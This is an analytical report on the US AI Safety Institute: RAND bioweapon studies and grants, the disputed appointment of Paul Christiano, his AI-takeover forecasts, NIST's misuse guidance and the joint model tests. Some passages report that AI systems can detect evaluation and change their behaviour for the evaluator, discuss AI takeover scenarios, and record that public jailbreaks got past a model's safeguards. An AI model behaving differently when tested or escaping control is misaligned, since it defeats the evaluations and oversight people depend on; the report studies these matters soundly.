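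Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted four scenarios and 15 teams of three people. In each scenario, two teams had different chatbots, so eight teams provided the main evidence about what the models added.

The models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, according to RAND's summary of the final report. DailyAI reported that the teams with a model produced slightly less viable plans than those with only the internet, and that no team's plan would have worked. Christopher Mouton, the lead researcher, warned that later models might still close the gap in knowledge.

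With so few teams, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and one unusually skilled or careless team might have shifted the average. RAND was less careful about this in its publicity. Its newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) told readers that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate" an attack, which the experiment could not establish. Walsh discussed the study among recent work whose limitations deserved attention, and quoted RAND's similarly firm conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk".

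Some of the members' criticisms apply to the final study more than others. It had a comparison group, so the charge of making claims without evidence no longer fits. However, Mouton and colleagues did not identify the two chatbots, so another laboratory could not repeat the experiment exactly. There may be good reasons to withhold details in work on biological weapons, but the result is still harder to check. The study's construct validity is also open to question, because it measured the quality of written plans and an attacker would also need practical skill.

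The complaint about peer review depends partly on what counts as peer review. RAND states that all its research reports undergo peer review, in a notice attached to publications such as *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, by Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025). RAND runs this process itself and decides whether to publish, whereas at an academic journal an editor with no stake in the work chooses the reviewers and can reject it. The members had asked for "robust review processes, such as academic peer review", which allows for other kinds of review. RAND's process might meet that standard, but outsiders would have to rely on RAND's own account of how strict it is.

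The January result also counts against DailyAI's charge of fearmongering and the suspicion that RAND's donors determined its conclusions, though one result cannot settle the matter. Open Philanthropy had given RAND millions of dollars because it thought advanced AI might be very dangerous, and RAND then published a study that found no added danger from the models of the day.

RAND researchers have since become more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models do raise the risk, and that many safety assessments have relied too heavily on attackers lacking tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into writing. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software,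 which might reduce the expertise a user needs. By August 2026 RAND was recommending nine ways to reduce the risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

These later publications make it harder to argue that the subject was too speculative for a federal agency to study, though they do not show that RAND's first report was sound, because the models had changed enormously in between. The members' point about method still holds, since measuring the danger well matters even more if the danger is real.

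### NIST's reply and the case for speed

NIST did not immediately answer Riotta's request for comment in December. Tabassi, then the agency's chief AI adviser, addressed the letter in an Associated Press interview in January. She said that NIST was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities". She also said that the agency guarded its scientific independence and was always the final author of its own work.

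She promised to meet the main procedural demand. She did not explain why NIST had reportedly told committee staff about two particular groups before any competition existed, name the groups, or say whether NIST had dropped them. The assurance about authorship is relevant to the fear that RAND would write the government's guidelines. It is less helpful if NIST's authors must rely on experiments that someone else designed and ran, because the choice of experiment can shape the conclusion.

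The order's July deadline gave NIST a strong reason to hurry. Tabassi told the Associated Press that she had called it "almost impossible", though she had added that her team was committed and was not starting from scratch. The team had "more than a dozen people". An ordinary grant competition takes months, from writing the notice to reviewing the proposals, and could have used up much of the time available. In March, Kaushik made a related argument about hiring, writing that the order's "aggressive timelines" required NIST to recruit quickly.

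RAND would have been an obvious candidate for a quick award because it had people working on both AI and biological weapons, and long experience of government research. Federal agencies can sometimes fund an organisation without a competition, usually after recording a justification. The Department of Homeland Security gave RAND a sole-source contract for research on misinformation in June 2022, according to Cruz's letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. A direct award from NIST would therefore have had a precedent, and would not in itself have been a sign of favouritism.

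The deadline did not persuade the members, who wrote that the work should not be "rushed at the expense of doing it right" and that developing new tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years". If the tests would take that long, NIST could not do good science on the timetable Biden had set, even if it paid outside researchers. But the order did not require finished tests for every danger by July, and preliminary guidance could still help companies that were already releasing models.

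Urgency is a better reason for skipping a competition than for not telling the public about the awards. It would have taken NIST very little time to publish a page naming the two groups, describing the research and explaining why it could not wait. The members' complaint that the public had no information about the awards is therefore valid even if NIST was right to want the research quickly.

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, trusted NIST more. In February 2024 she told VentureBeat that the agency was "sort of the adults in the room" on AI standards. She thought its slow announcements were normal given the vetting that federal appointments require, and that placing the institute at NIST suggested a preference for science over politics. She also stressed that NIST's staff were government employees who did not change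 with each administration.

That is true of most of the agency's scientists, but it is less reassuring about the institute's leaders, because Raimondo, a political appointee, had just chosen a White House aide to direct it. Chowdhury said she knew nothing about the plans for research grants, so her confidence in NIST is little evidence that it handled these awards properly.

She was more pointed about money, calling the institute an "unfunded mandate" and saying that Britain had $100 million for similar work. Congress did not provide the institute's first $10 million until March 2024. NIST may have planned to pay for the awards from elsewhere in its annual budget of about $1.6 billion, but in February VentureBeat could not establish where the institute's funding would come from. The members therefore had a practical reason to request a briefing on the use of funds.

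### What became of the awards

It is not clear whether NIST ever made the two awards. Tabassi still described a competitive process as an option in January 2024, and VentureBeat still called the RAND award a "potential grant" in March.

In his letter to Matheny that September, Cruz tried to show that RAND was close to the Biden administration. A payment from NIST would have supported his argument, but he cited two Homeland Security contracts and none from NIST. This is some evidence that NIST had made no award by then. However, his examples were about misinformation, and he might not have looked for a NIST grant. He also asked RAND to list every federal grant and contract since January 2021 that related to AI or misinformation, which suggests that he did not have a complete list.

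None of these accounts records a payment from the institute to RAND. The best place to check is USAspending, the public database of federal awards that Cruz used for the Homeland Security contracts. NIST could have dropped RAND and funded another group, or abandoned the plan. Without an award record or a statement from NIST, the published accounts support only the conclusion that the agency planned to fund outside research and that two anonymous people said RAND would be a recipient.

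## The reported objections of NIST staff to Paul Christiano's appointment

In early March 2024, while NIST's plans for the research awards were still unclear, VentureBeat reported that NIST faced "an internal crisis" because staff members and scientists were threatening to resign if Paul Christiano joined the AI Safety Institute. Raimondo announced his appointment to a senior post there about six weeks later. VentureBeat had published very little evidence for its story, but other outlets repeated it, and so did Senate Republicans in a memo later that year.

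### What VentureBeat reported

At least two people "with direct knowledge of the situation" told VentureBeat about the threats and asked to remain anonymous. One of them alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process "without anyone knowing until today". VentureBeat also reported an unattributed claim that the choice had come directly from Raimondo. It wrote that employees were angry because they feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

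VentureBeat described that fear in its own words and quoted nobody who felt it. Readers can't tell whether the staff complained about effective altruism or only about a secretive hire, which the reporter then linked to the movement. VentureBeat had already been writing about a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI safety and security. Someone with a grievance against the movement might have gone to VentureBeat because of that coverage, or the reporter might have been quick to connect a different grievance to the movement.

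The article gave no number of employees and included no letter or email. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but had not heard back when it published.

VentureBeat seems to have revised its article *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*. In what is apparently an earlier version, reposted on another website, the only named expert, Divyansh Kaushik, sympathises with the staff. The other version adds his opinion that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work, and describes the post as "non-political". People who read the story early got a more one-sided account.

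The description of the post as "non-political" is relevant to the complaint that Raimondo chose Christiano herself. It is normal for a cabinet secretary to pick a political appointee personally, and the appointee usually leaves when the administration changes. Other federal employees are supposed to be hired on merit and can stay on. Christiano stayed after Biden left office, and the OpenAI Foundation now describes his government experience as "spanning two administrations". If Raimondo chose him herself for a non-political post, NIST's scientists had some reason to ask who had assessed his qualifications.

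### How far to believe it

Effective altruists on one of their online forums disagreed about how much of the article to believe. One doubted that the anonymous sources worked at NIST. VentureBeat had not said that they did, and another reader argued that it would have if it could, because that would have strengthened the story. Someone replied that an employee might have worried that NIST would trace the leak. This is plausible, and "direct knowledge" is vague enough to cover a NIST scientist, a Commerce Department official or a congressional aide.

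Others argued about the word "revolt" in the headline. One reader thought a threat to resign was a concrete thing to report and the story was more likely than not to be broadly right, but conceded that the headline would be misleading if only one or two people had made threats. Someone else pointed out that the two sources might themselves be the unhappy employees, in which case the revolt could have consisted of two people.

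The timing is another reason for caution. If nobody knew about the hire until the day VentureBeat published, as one source alleged, then the threats to resign were only hours old. Few employees would have had time to decide whether to leave, and people who threaten to resign on the day they hear bad news may not follow through.

However, the sources were right about the appointment itself, which outsiders could later check. They knew about it about six weeks before Raimondo announced it, so they had access to someone well informed. This makes the rest of their account more credible, though they could have known about the hire without knowing how many scientists were ready to leave over it.

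No other outlet appears to have independently confirmed the threats. The Daily Beast wrote a week later of "a mutiny brewing" at NIST, but it was retelling VentureBeat's report. No named employee is on record as objecting to Christiano, and there is no public record of anyone resigning over him. The lack of resignations is only weak evidence against the reported threats, because scientists can threaten to leave and then stay, or leave quietly and give another reason.

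Some people at NIST probably did object to Christiano's appointment, since two sources described the objection and it is consistent with how the agency usually works. The published evidence does not show how many people objected or how senior they were, and it is too limited to justify the word "revolt".

### Measuring hypothetical risks

VentureBeat described the staff's fears in one sentence. Kaushik came closest to making the scientific case for them. He sympathised with their apprehension and told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded". He wanted the institute to use "the best measurement scientists" and to build on NIST's strengths instead of remaking its mission. He was speaking about how scientists in the staff's position would feel, so his sympathy does not confirm that anyone had threatened to resign.

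The staff's worry is most persuasive where testing depends on judgment. A fingerprint test has known right answers, but a test of whether an AI model could escape human control does not. The tester has to decide which tasks are a fair substitute for escaping, how much help to give the model, and what score should worry people. In March 2024 there was no agreed method for making these decisions, so they would depend heavily on whoever ran the tests.

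A tester who already expected a catastrophe might, without being dishonest, choose tasks that made models look dangerous and treat ambiguous results as warnings. The mistake would be hard to discover later, because if no catastrophe followed, the tester could credit the precautions. NIST depends on companies choosing to follow its advice, so it could lose influence if people merely suspected this bias.

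This argument does not rely on any grant, board seat or financial interest, but it applies equally to a tester who thinks the danger is nonsense and could choose tasks that make models look harmless. NIST could not have found a competent head of AI safety with no opinion about AI risk, but it could have published its methods, set its thresholds before seeing the results, and asked sceptics to review both. These safeguards would have protected the institute from the biases of Christiano or anyone else in the job.

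Few people in early 2024 had tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and Christiano had launched one of the first projects to do so from outside the AI companies. Many people who took up this work early did so because they were worried about AI, so the institute would have lost much of the available expertise if it had excluded everyone with that worry.

Christiano later described a problem that makes the measurement even harder. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A fingerprint does not change when NIST examines it, so the scientists were right to doubt that their usual methods would carry over. But the error Christiano described would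 tend to make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a critic of an alarmed tester would expect safe models to look dangerous.

### What the executive order required

Kaushik also gave the main reply to the staff's objections. He told VentureBeat that Biden's executive order specifically assigned NIST and the institute work on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this work. On X he wrote that, given the order's deadlines, a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon".

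His description of the order was imprecise, since Biden had assigned much of the weapons work to other departments. But NIST's own tasks, on benchmarks and red-teaming, also involved weapons, so the agency could not refuse the subject. Any employee who thought the subject too speculative for a measurement agency was disagreeing with the president's instructions, which a different appointee would also have had to follow.

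It is less obvious that Christiano was extremely qualified in weapons, as one effective altruist who read the article also noticed. He has a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, and the U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned no training in chemistry, biology or nuclear physics when it described his career. Kaushik's praise makes more sense as a comment on testing models. A good test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen needs one person who knows how to get the best performance from it and another who knows whether its answers would work in a laboratory. Christiano could be the first, and the institute could find the second elsewhere in the government.

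Kaushik did not think these qualifications settled the matter. He said the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for making sure that any appointment stayed "true to science". He hoped that if NIST's "superstar scientists" quit, Raimondo would consider what she was losing for the sake of one person and "reconsider her choice". He thought Christiano could do the work, but that hiring him might not be worth it if NIST lost people who were harder to replace.

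### The April announcement

Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment, announcing it in mid-April along with four others. His page in NIST's staff directory, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, dates from 17 April. He was to design and run tests of advanced models and contribute guidance on how companies should reduce the risks.

His beliefs could have more influence on that second duty, recommending safeguards. A test can show what share of questions about pathogens a model answers correctly. Recommending a safeguard also requires judging how likely a disaster is and how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent one. Scientists who agree about the test result may disagree about those judgments.

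In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Raimondo said the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and called the five appointees "the best in their fields". She did not mention effective altruism, the reported threats or how the department had selected anyone. Press releases normally omit such details, but the omission left the complaint about a rushed hire unanswered. The announcement is consistent with the claim that she picked Christiano herself, though cabinet secretaries often announce choices that other people have made.

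NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, came closer to addressing the scientists' concern when she welcomed the five as people who would "help establish the measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI. She was in effect agreeing that this science did not yet exist. Her support is some evidence in favour of the appointments, since she was responsible for NIST's scientific reputation, but she also worked for Raimondo and could hardly have criticised them in the same announcement.

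### The "doomer" headlines

Much of the coverage was about Christiano's view of AI risk. "Doomer" is slang, usually insulting, for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. SiliconANGLE (2024) said others had called him "a former AI doomer". Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) said he was on record as giving a 50% chance that AI "will wipe out humanity". The Daily Beast had reported in March that he saw the odds of AI "eradicating humanity as a coin flip".

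Fudzilla's headline got Christiano's job wrong, since Kelly ran the institute. Both outlets also misreported his forecast, because his figure of about 50% was not for human extinction.

The figure comes from *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, an interview released by the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless on 24 April 2023. The hosts asked him about the scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast transformation once AI arrived and that his own view was "a little bit less" extreme. Christiano expected the change to speed up more gradually.

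He then gave two estimates, which Bove (2023) quoted in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. One was "a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" in which many or most humans die. The other was that overall there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. The larger estimate covers more kinds of disaster and applies only if people build human-level AI.

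Journalists who wrote about the interview in 2023 chose different numbers. Bove's headline gives the 10 to 20% figure and correctly attaches it to a takeover with many or most people dead. The podcast's own preview, Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, does the same and does not mention 50%. TechRadar put the 50% in its headline but kept the word "doom". The hosts added to the confusion by labelling part of the conversation "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" in their list of topics.

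"Doom" is easy to misread, because most people would take it to mean that everybody dies. Christiano saw people misinterpreting his numbers and wrote a post later in 2023 to separate the events he had in mind. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* turns his estimates into charts. They fit together like this:

| Event | Estimate | How he reached the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build, plus 7% for later systems that AI builds |
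| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for a takeover, plus the same 9% for deaths without one, plus 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

He used "powerful AI" to mean systems good enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most" to mean more than half. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

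His "50-50 chance of doom" on the podcast probably corresponds to the 46% in the last row. More than half of that, 26 percentage points, covers futures in which most people are still alive ten years later. They might be living under AI systems they cannot control, or in a society that has made a terrible and permanent mistake. His estimate for most people dying was 20%, and even that included outcomes with billions of survivors. Fudzilla and The Daily Beast attached the probability of the broadest event to a description more extreme than the narrowest one.

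The Daily Beast's article included a post on X by Liron Shapira, who wrote that Christiano gave "a 50% chance of doom once AI systems are human-level". This wording was better than the article's own text, which changed "doom" to AI "wiping out humanity" and dropped the condition that AI systems first reach human level.

Christiano called his estimates best guesses, said that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He wrote that only the 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He had also accounted for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would have raised the 15% to about 50%, although he doubted that the idea of no effort at all was fully coherent.

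A NIST scientist might not find the correct figures very reassuring. A 20% chance that most people die is an extraordinary belief, and someone who thought Christiano too alarmed to run an impartial test would have little reason to change their mind on learning that the number was 20 and not 50. A measurement scientist might object more to the form of the estimates, since a percentage looks like a measurement and these were not. Christiano had said so himself, which suggests that he could tell a guess from a finding, an important quality in a tester. But his caution about his own guesses could not show how he would handle ambiguous results.

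### His forecasts in 2026

Christiano has since become more worried, and some of his recent statements are closer to what the headlines attributed to him in 2024. In November 2026, he opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hoped that governments would slow development, making the true risk lower.

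This time he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and "call[ing] the shots", with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he considered it terrible even if nobody did, because humans would no longer govern themselves.

Wells's subtitle was nonetheless "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given him some excuse for it by telling the audience that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. That claim is startling but weaker than the subtitle, because the most likely of many causes of death can still have a probability well under half.

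The following week, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

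These forecasts are hard to compare with those of 2023. The older estimate of 22% was for a takeover at any time and allowed for efforts to prevent one, whereas the newer estimate of even odds covers three years and assumes a race. Still, Christiano now sees a serious chance of disaster within months, so he is plainly more alarmed than he was. His change of mind doesn't make the 2024 headlines accurate, because they were about what he had said by then.

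Raimondo hired Christiano to evaluate AI models, but he no longer runs the government's tests. On his website, he describes himself as the former technical lead of the institute and then of the center. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, the foundation announced that, as an adviser to the center, he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI.

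## Whether the institute's published work showed the feared influence

People who objected to Christiano's appointment feared that an official who expected disaster would distort the institute's science. If they were right, the institute's publications might cover subjects that Biden had not assigned, or report tests that exaggerated the danger. The institute's main outputs before it was renamed were a draft guide for AI developers, agreements with two companies, and tests of two models, conducted jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute.

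### The draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), first appeared as a draft in July 2024, the month of the executive order's deadline. The order had already required guidelines on managing the risks of such models, and the institute quoted that part of section 4.1 in the draft.

The advice was voluntary. It asked a developer to:

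1. List "threat profiles", each describing a malicious actor, what that actor might try to do, and the abilities a model would need to help.
2. Estimate how much the model would add to the tools the actor already has, and decide how much risk is unacceptable.
3. Protect the model from theft, and halt development if the protection is inadequate.
4. Measure the model's dangerous abilities, and have independent red teams try to get past its safeguards.
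5. Release the model only when the risk is within the company's own tolerance, then monitor for misuse and report on it.

The institute covered only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. It excluded accidental harms and gave no advice on keeping a model from escaping human control, although the definition of a dual-use model it copied from the order mentions that danger. Christiano is best known for his work on this problem, so an institute that had shaped its agenda to suit him would probably have covered it, especially as the order gave it a justification.

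People who wanted more attention to present harms had better grounds for complaint, because the institute also left bias and discrimination out of this document. It referred readers to other guidance, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 risks (NIST, 2024), so NIST had not abandoned those subjects.

The institute was fairly cautious in measuring risk. It warned that a cheap test may suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test does not confirm, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than a model's abilities. Other advice leaned towards precaution. For instance, the institute advised developers to allow for abilities that their tests had missed and to consider leaving a "margin of safety" before release. Engineers in many fields leave such margins, so this is weak evidence of an unusual fear of AI.

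Christiano is more likely to have influenced the advice to halt development, since his duties included guidance on reducing risks. But AI companies had already adopted policies based on danger thresholds, and the institute cited four of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Magic. The institute also let each company decide how much risk was acceptable, the judgment that a person's beliefs about catastrophe would affect most. The draft lists no individual authors, so readers cannot tell which parts, if any, Christiano wrote.

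### Counting the references

Senator Cruz later complained that the institute had cited the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, "multiple times", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. He was right about the citations. The first draft has 50 endnotes, which refer to 61 different works and one statute. Eight of the works name or link to GovAI or to one of four other groups that study AI risk:

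| Group | Works | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 3 | Sharing information about models; access for outside researchers; releasing powerful models openly |
| RAND | 2 | The experiment on biological attacks; protecting models from theft |
| METR | 1 | How much later improvements add to a model's abilities |
| Epoch AI | 1 | Growth in the computing power used for training |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 1 | Responding to problems after release |

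The five groups account for 13% of the total, and RAND alone accounts for two works, or 3%. The 13% is not exactly the share that came from organisations Open Philanthropy funded, because the endnotes do not show who paid for the research. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND are on record, and it also funded ARC, where METR began.

Even the higher figure could be too low, because the institute listed many papers only by author. One of these describes a test of hazardous knowledge that the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, helped to create. GovAI researchers wrote another, on risk thresholds. Getting an exact figure would mean looking up every author's employer and that employer's donors at the time.

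Even an exact figure would show only what the institute's staff had read and thought worth citing. They also cited 12 policies and reports published by AI companies, about 20% of the total. By Cruz's reasoning, the companies influenced the guidance more than the five research groups did. That may be partly true, but a guide to what developers should do would naturally refer to what they were already doing.

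Why the institute cited a source matters more than how often it did. It cited RAND's biological experiment, which found no measurable added risk, where it told developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker. The research paper it cited most often, in three notes, was by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that people should judge open models by the risk they add to what already exists. Kapoor is a prominent sceptic of alarming claims about AI. Looking only at the GovAI citations would miss both of these sources.

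Few people had written in detail about how to prevent model theft, so an official with no ties to effective altruism might well have cited RAND's report on the subject too. A critic could better test for influence by tracing a disputed recommendation to one of these groups and checking whether the institute had ignored good evidence against it. Cruz did not attempt this in his letter.

### Public comments and the second draft

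The substantive criticism came from organisations that the advice would affect. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, called the institute's draft a "productive first step", but thought efforts to understand and reduce misuse were still "in their infancy". In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), SIIA asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for carrying it out, and to consult its own consortium before finishing the document.

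SIIA objected most strongly to the advice that companies widen access to a model only once they have managed the risk. It thought this would be extremely hard for any developer and perhaps impossible for developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The advice was voluntary, but SIIA pointed out that lawmakers had begun writing NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado.

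The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, had similar concerns. It accused the institute of expecting developers to follow safety protocols that did not yet exist. It also argued that businesses that adapt a model for a particular use are often better placed to prevent harm than the original developer.

The alliance's other main request was that the institute adopt a standard of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing technology makes possible. Another Commerce Department agency had just recommended this standard. The alliance's criticism was partly fair. The institute had told developers to make this comparison when they assessed a threat, but had not applied it consistently in its advice on safeguards.

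These complaints about immature methods overlap with the House Science Committee's letter and with Kaushik's account of what worried NIST's scientists. SIIA made them without mentioning effective altruism, Christiano or Open Philanthropy.

The institute published a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then it had a more direct mandate, since a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024 had told the institute by name to write such guidance. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), it answered the critics in several ways:

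- **Marginal risk:** it stated that the guidance applies to the additional or novel risk a model introduces.
- **Other businesses:** it added a section on the parts that cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and others can play.
- **Immature science:** it acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current methods, which went some way towards SIIA's "aspirational" label.
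- **Release decisions:** it dropped the advice to set a risk threshold for every threat, and no longer listed cancellation among the options for a risky release.
- **Open models:** it suggested releasing a model in stages, for example by offering access through the developer's own service before publishing the weights.

The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but the institute kept the advice to halt development when a company cannot protect a dangerous model from theft.

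Research groups cited in the first draft had also sent comments. Schuett, Williams and colleagues set out GovAI's in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. IAPS proposed reorganising the objectives to follow a model's life from before training to after an incident. The institute added a life-cycle diagram but kept its seven objectives in much the same order, so IAPS seems to have got less of what it wanted than the AI Alliance did.

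Most of these changes favoured companies and open-model developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists controlled the document. But the institute also added long appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, which people worried about catastrophe had reason to welcome. It added references to both two pieces by Kapoor and his fellow sceptic Arvind Narayanan and a page from ARC, the nonprofit that Christiano had founded.

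The institute could not finish the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, under Biden because comments on the second draft were open until March 2025. It was still a draft in August 2025, according to the updated version of *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024).

### The company agreements and the joint tests

The institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements set terms for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Biden's order had not required these agreements. NIST presented them as building on the order and on promises AI companies had made to the White House.

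The first published result was a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes examined before its release in October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with an earlier version and with two OpenAI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results for the American tests:

| Subject | Method | Result | In the 2023 order? |
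|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks | Well below human experts in most areas; sometimes above them when the model could use biology software | Yes |
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges | Solved 32.5%; the best comparison model solved 35% | Yes |
| Software and AI development | Improving other machine-learning models | 57% of the best human improvement; the best comparison model managed 48% | Not by name |
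| Safeguards | Publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into answering harmful requests | The jailbreaks worked in most cases | Yes, as red-teaming |

The cyber result illustrates the limits of such figures. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they calculated the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores on individual tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the standard deviation is about 0.47 and the standard error is roughly 7.5 percentage points. That is three times the gap between the models, so the test gave no real reason to think that either was better at hacking.

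NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The institutes also cautioned against treating their findings as showing whether a model was safe to release. A tester trying to alarm the public would not have included these caveats. The Center for AI Policy, which was lobbying for legislation, said the same results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

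The American tests in the table used public sets of questions and tasks designed by other researchers, which limited the testers' freedom to pick tasks that would make the model look dangerous. For biology, the institute chose questions about practical laboratory work because models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge. The questions were still multiple choice, so the House members' doubt about construct validity applies to them too.

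The institutes also tuned the software that let the models use tools so that it worked especially well with Claude, because they did not want to underestimate a new model's dangerous abilities. This precaution makes sense, but it could have inflated Claude's scores, and the institutes acknowledged that it could create arbitrary differences between the models. They also noted that their tests could have understated Claude's abilities, because they had spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost, and the model might do better with a larger budget.

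The institute also did not obviously protect Anthropic, which Christiano had helped oversee until that April. It reported that most jailbreaks got past the safeguards it tested, though it added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. The published results cannot show what the institute told Anthropic privately or whether Christiano took part.

The tests of AI development are the best evidence for the critics. Biden's order had listed cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of areas to test, but had not mentioned models that improve other models. People who fear an AI takeover particularly worry about this ability, because AI systems that can build better ones might advance faster than anyone can control. Biden did tell the institute to test for something similar in the October 2024 memorandum, but he issued it two days after Claude's release.

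Christiano may well have argued for including the subject, but the order's examples were not meant to be complete, and the British institute tested the same ability. NIST said it included the subject because a model that cannot do a harmful task itself might help someone build software that can. The results were undramatic. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code, so the subject no longer looks like an odd choice.

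The two institutes repeated most of this exercise with OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. NIST listed three subjects (cyber, biology, and software and AI development), with no separate category for safeguards. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers the same three.

### The center's agenda after June 2025

The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, but the testing continued. Because the renamed center stopped publishing reports in 2026, the clearest evidence of its agenda comes from 2025 and from the companies it worked with.

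| Subject | The institute | The center |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tests of Claude and o1; an appendix to the guidance | Tests of OpenAI's models |
| Chemistry and biology | Biology tests of Claude and o1; an appendix on both subjects | Tests of OpenAI's models; red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse |
| Jailbreaks and product security | Jailbreaks of Claude | Tests of Anthropic's jailbreak defences and of OpenAI's products |
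| AI development | Tests of Claude and o1 | Not among the subjects OpenAI named |
| Chinese models | Not part of the joint tests | An evaluation of DeepSeek's models |

OpenAI said the center had tested its models' abilities in cyber, "chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains". The last group could include AI development. Anthropic said the center and the British institute had tried to find weaknesses in its jailbreak defences on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Opus 4 came out shortly before the renaming and Opus 4.1 shortly after, so the work seems to have continued through it.

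The evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was a clearer departure. In September 2025 the center compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and reported that they were less capable and much easier to hijack or jailbreak. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's positions. The methods for testing hacking and safeguards were familiar, but the center was now using them to compare a foreign rival with American companies. The joint tests had not included a similar check for political content.

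If officials who distrusted the institute's earlier leaders still wanted it to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, then people did not have to be effective altruists to think these subjects important. That weakens the claim that EA ties explain why the institute chose those subjects. The ties could still have had an effect, because two administrations can agree on what to test while their testers interpret the results differently.

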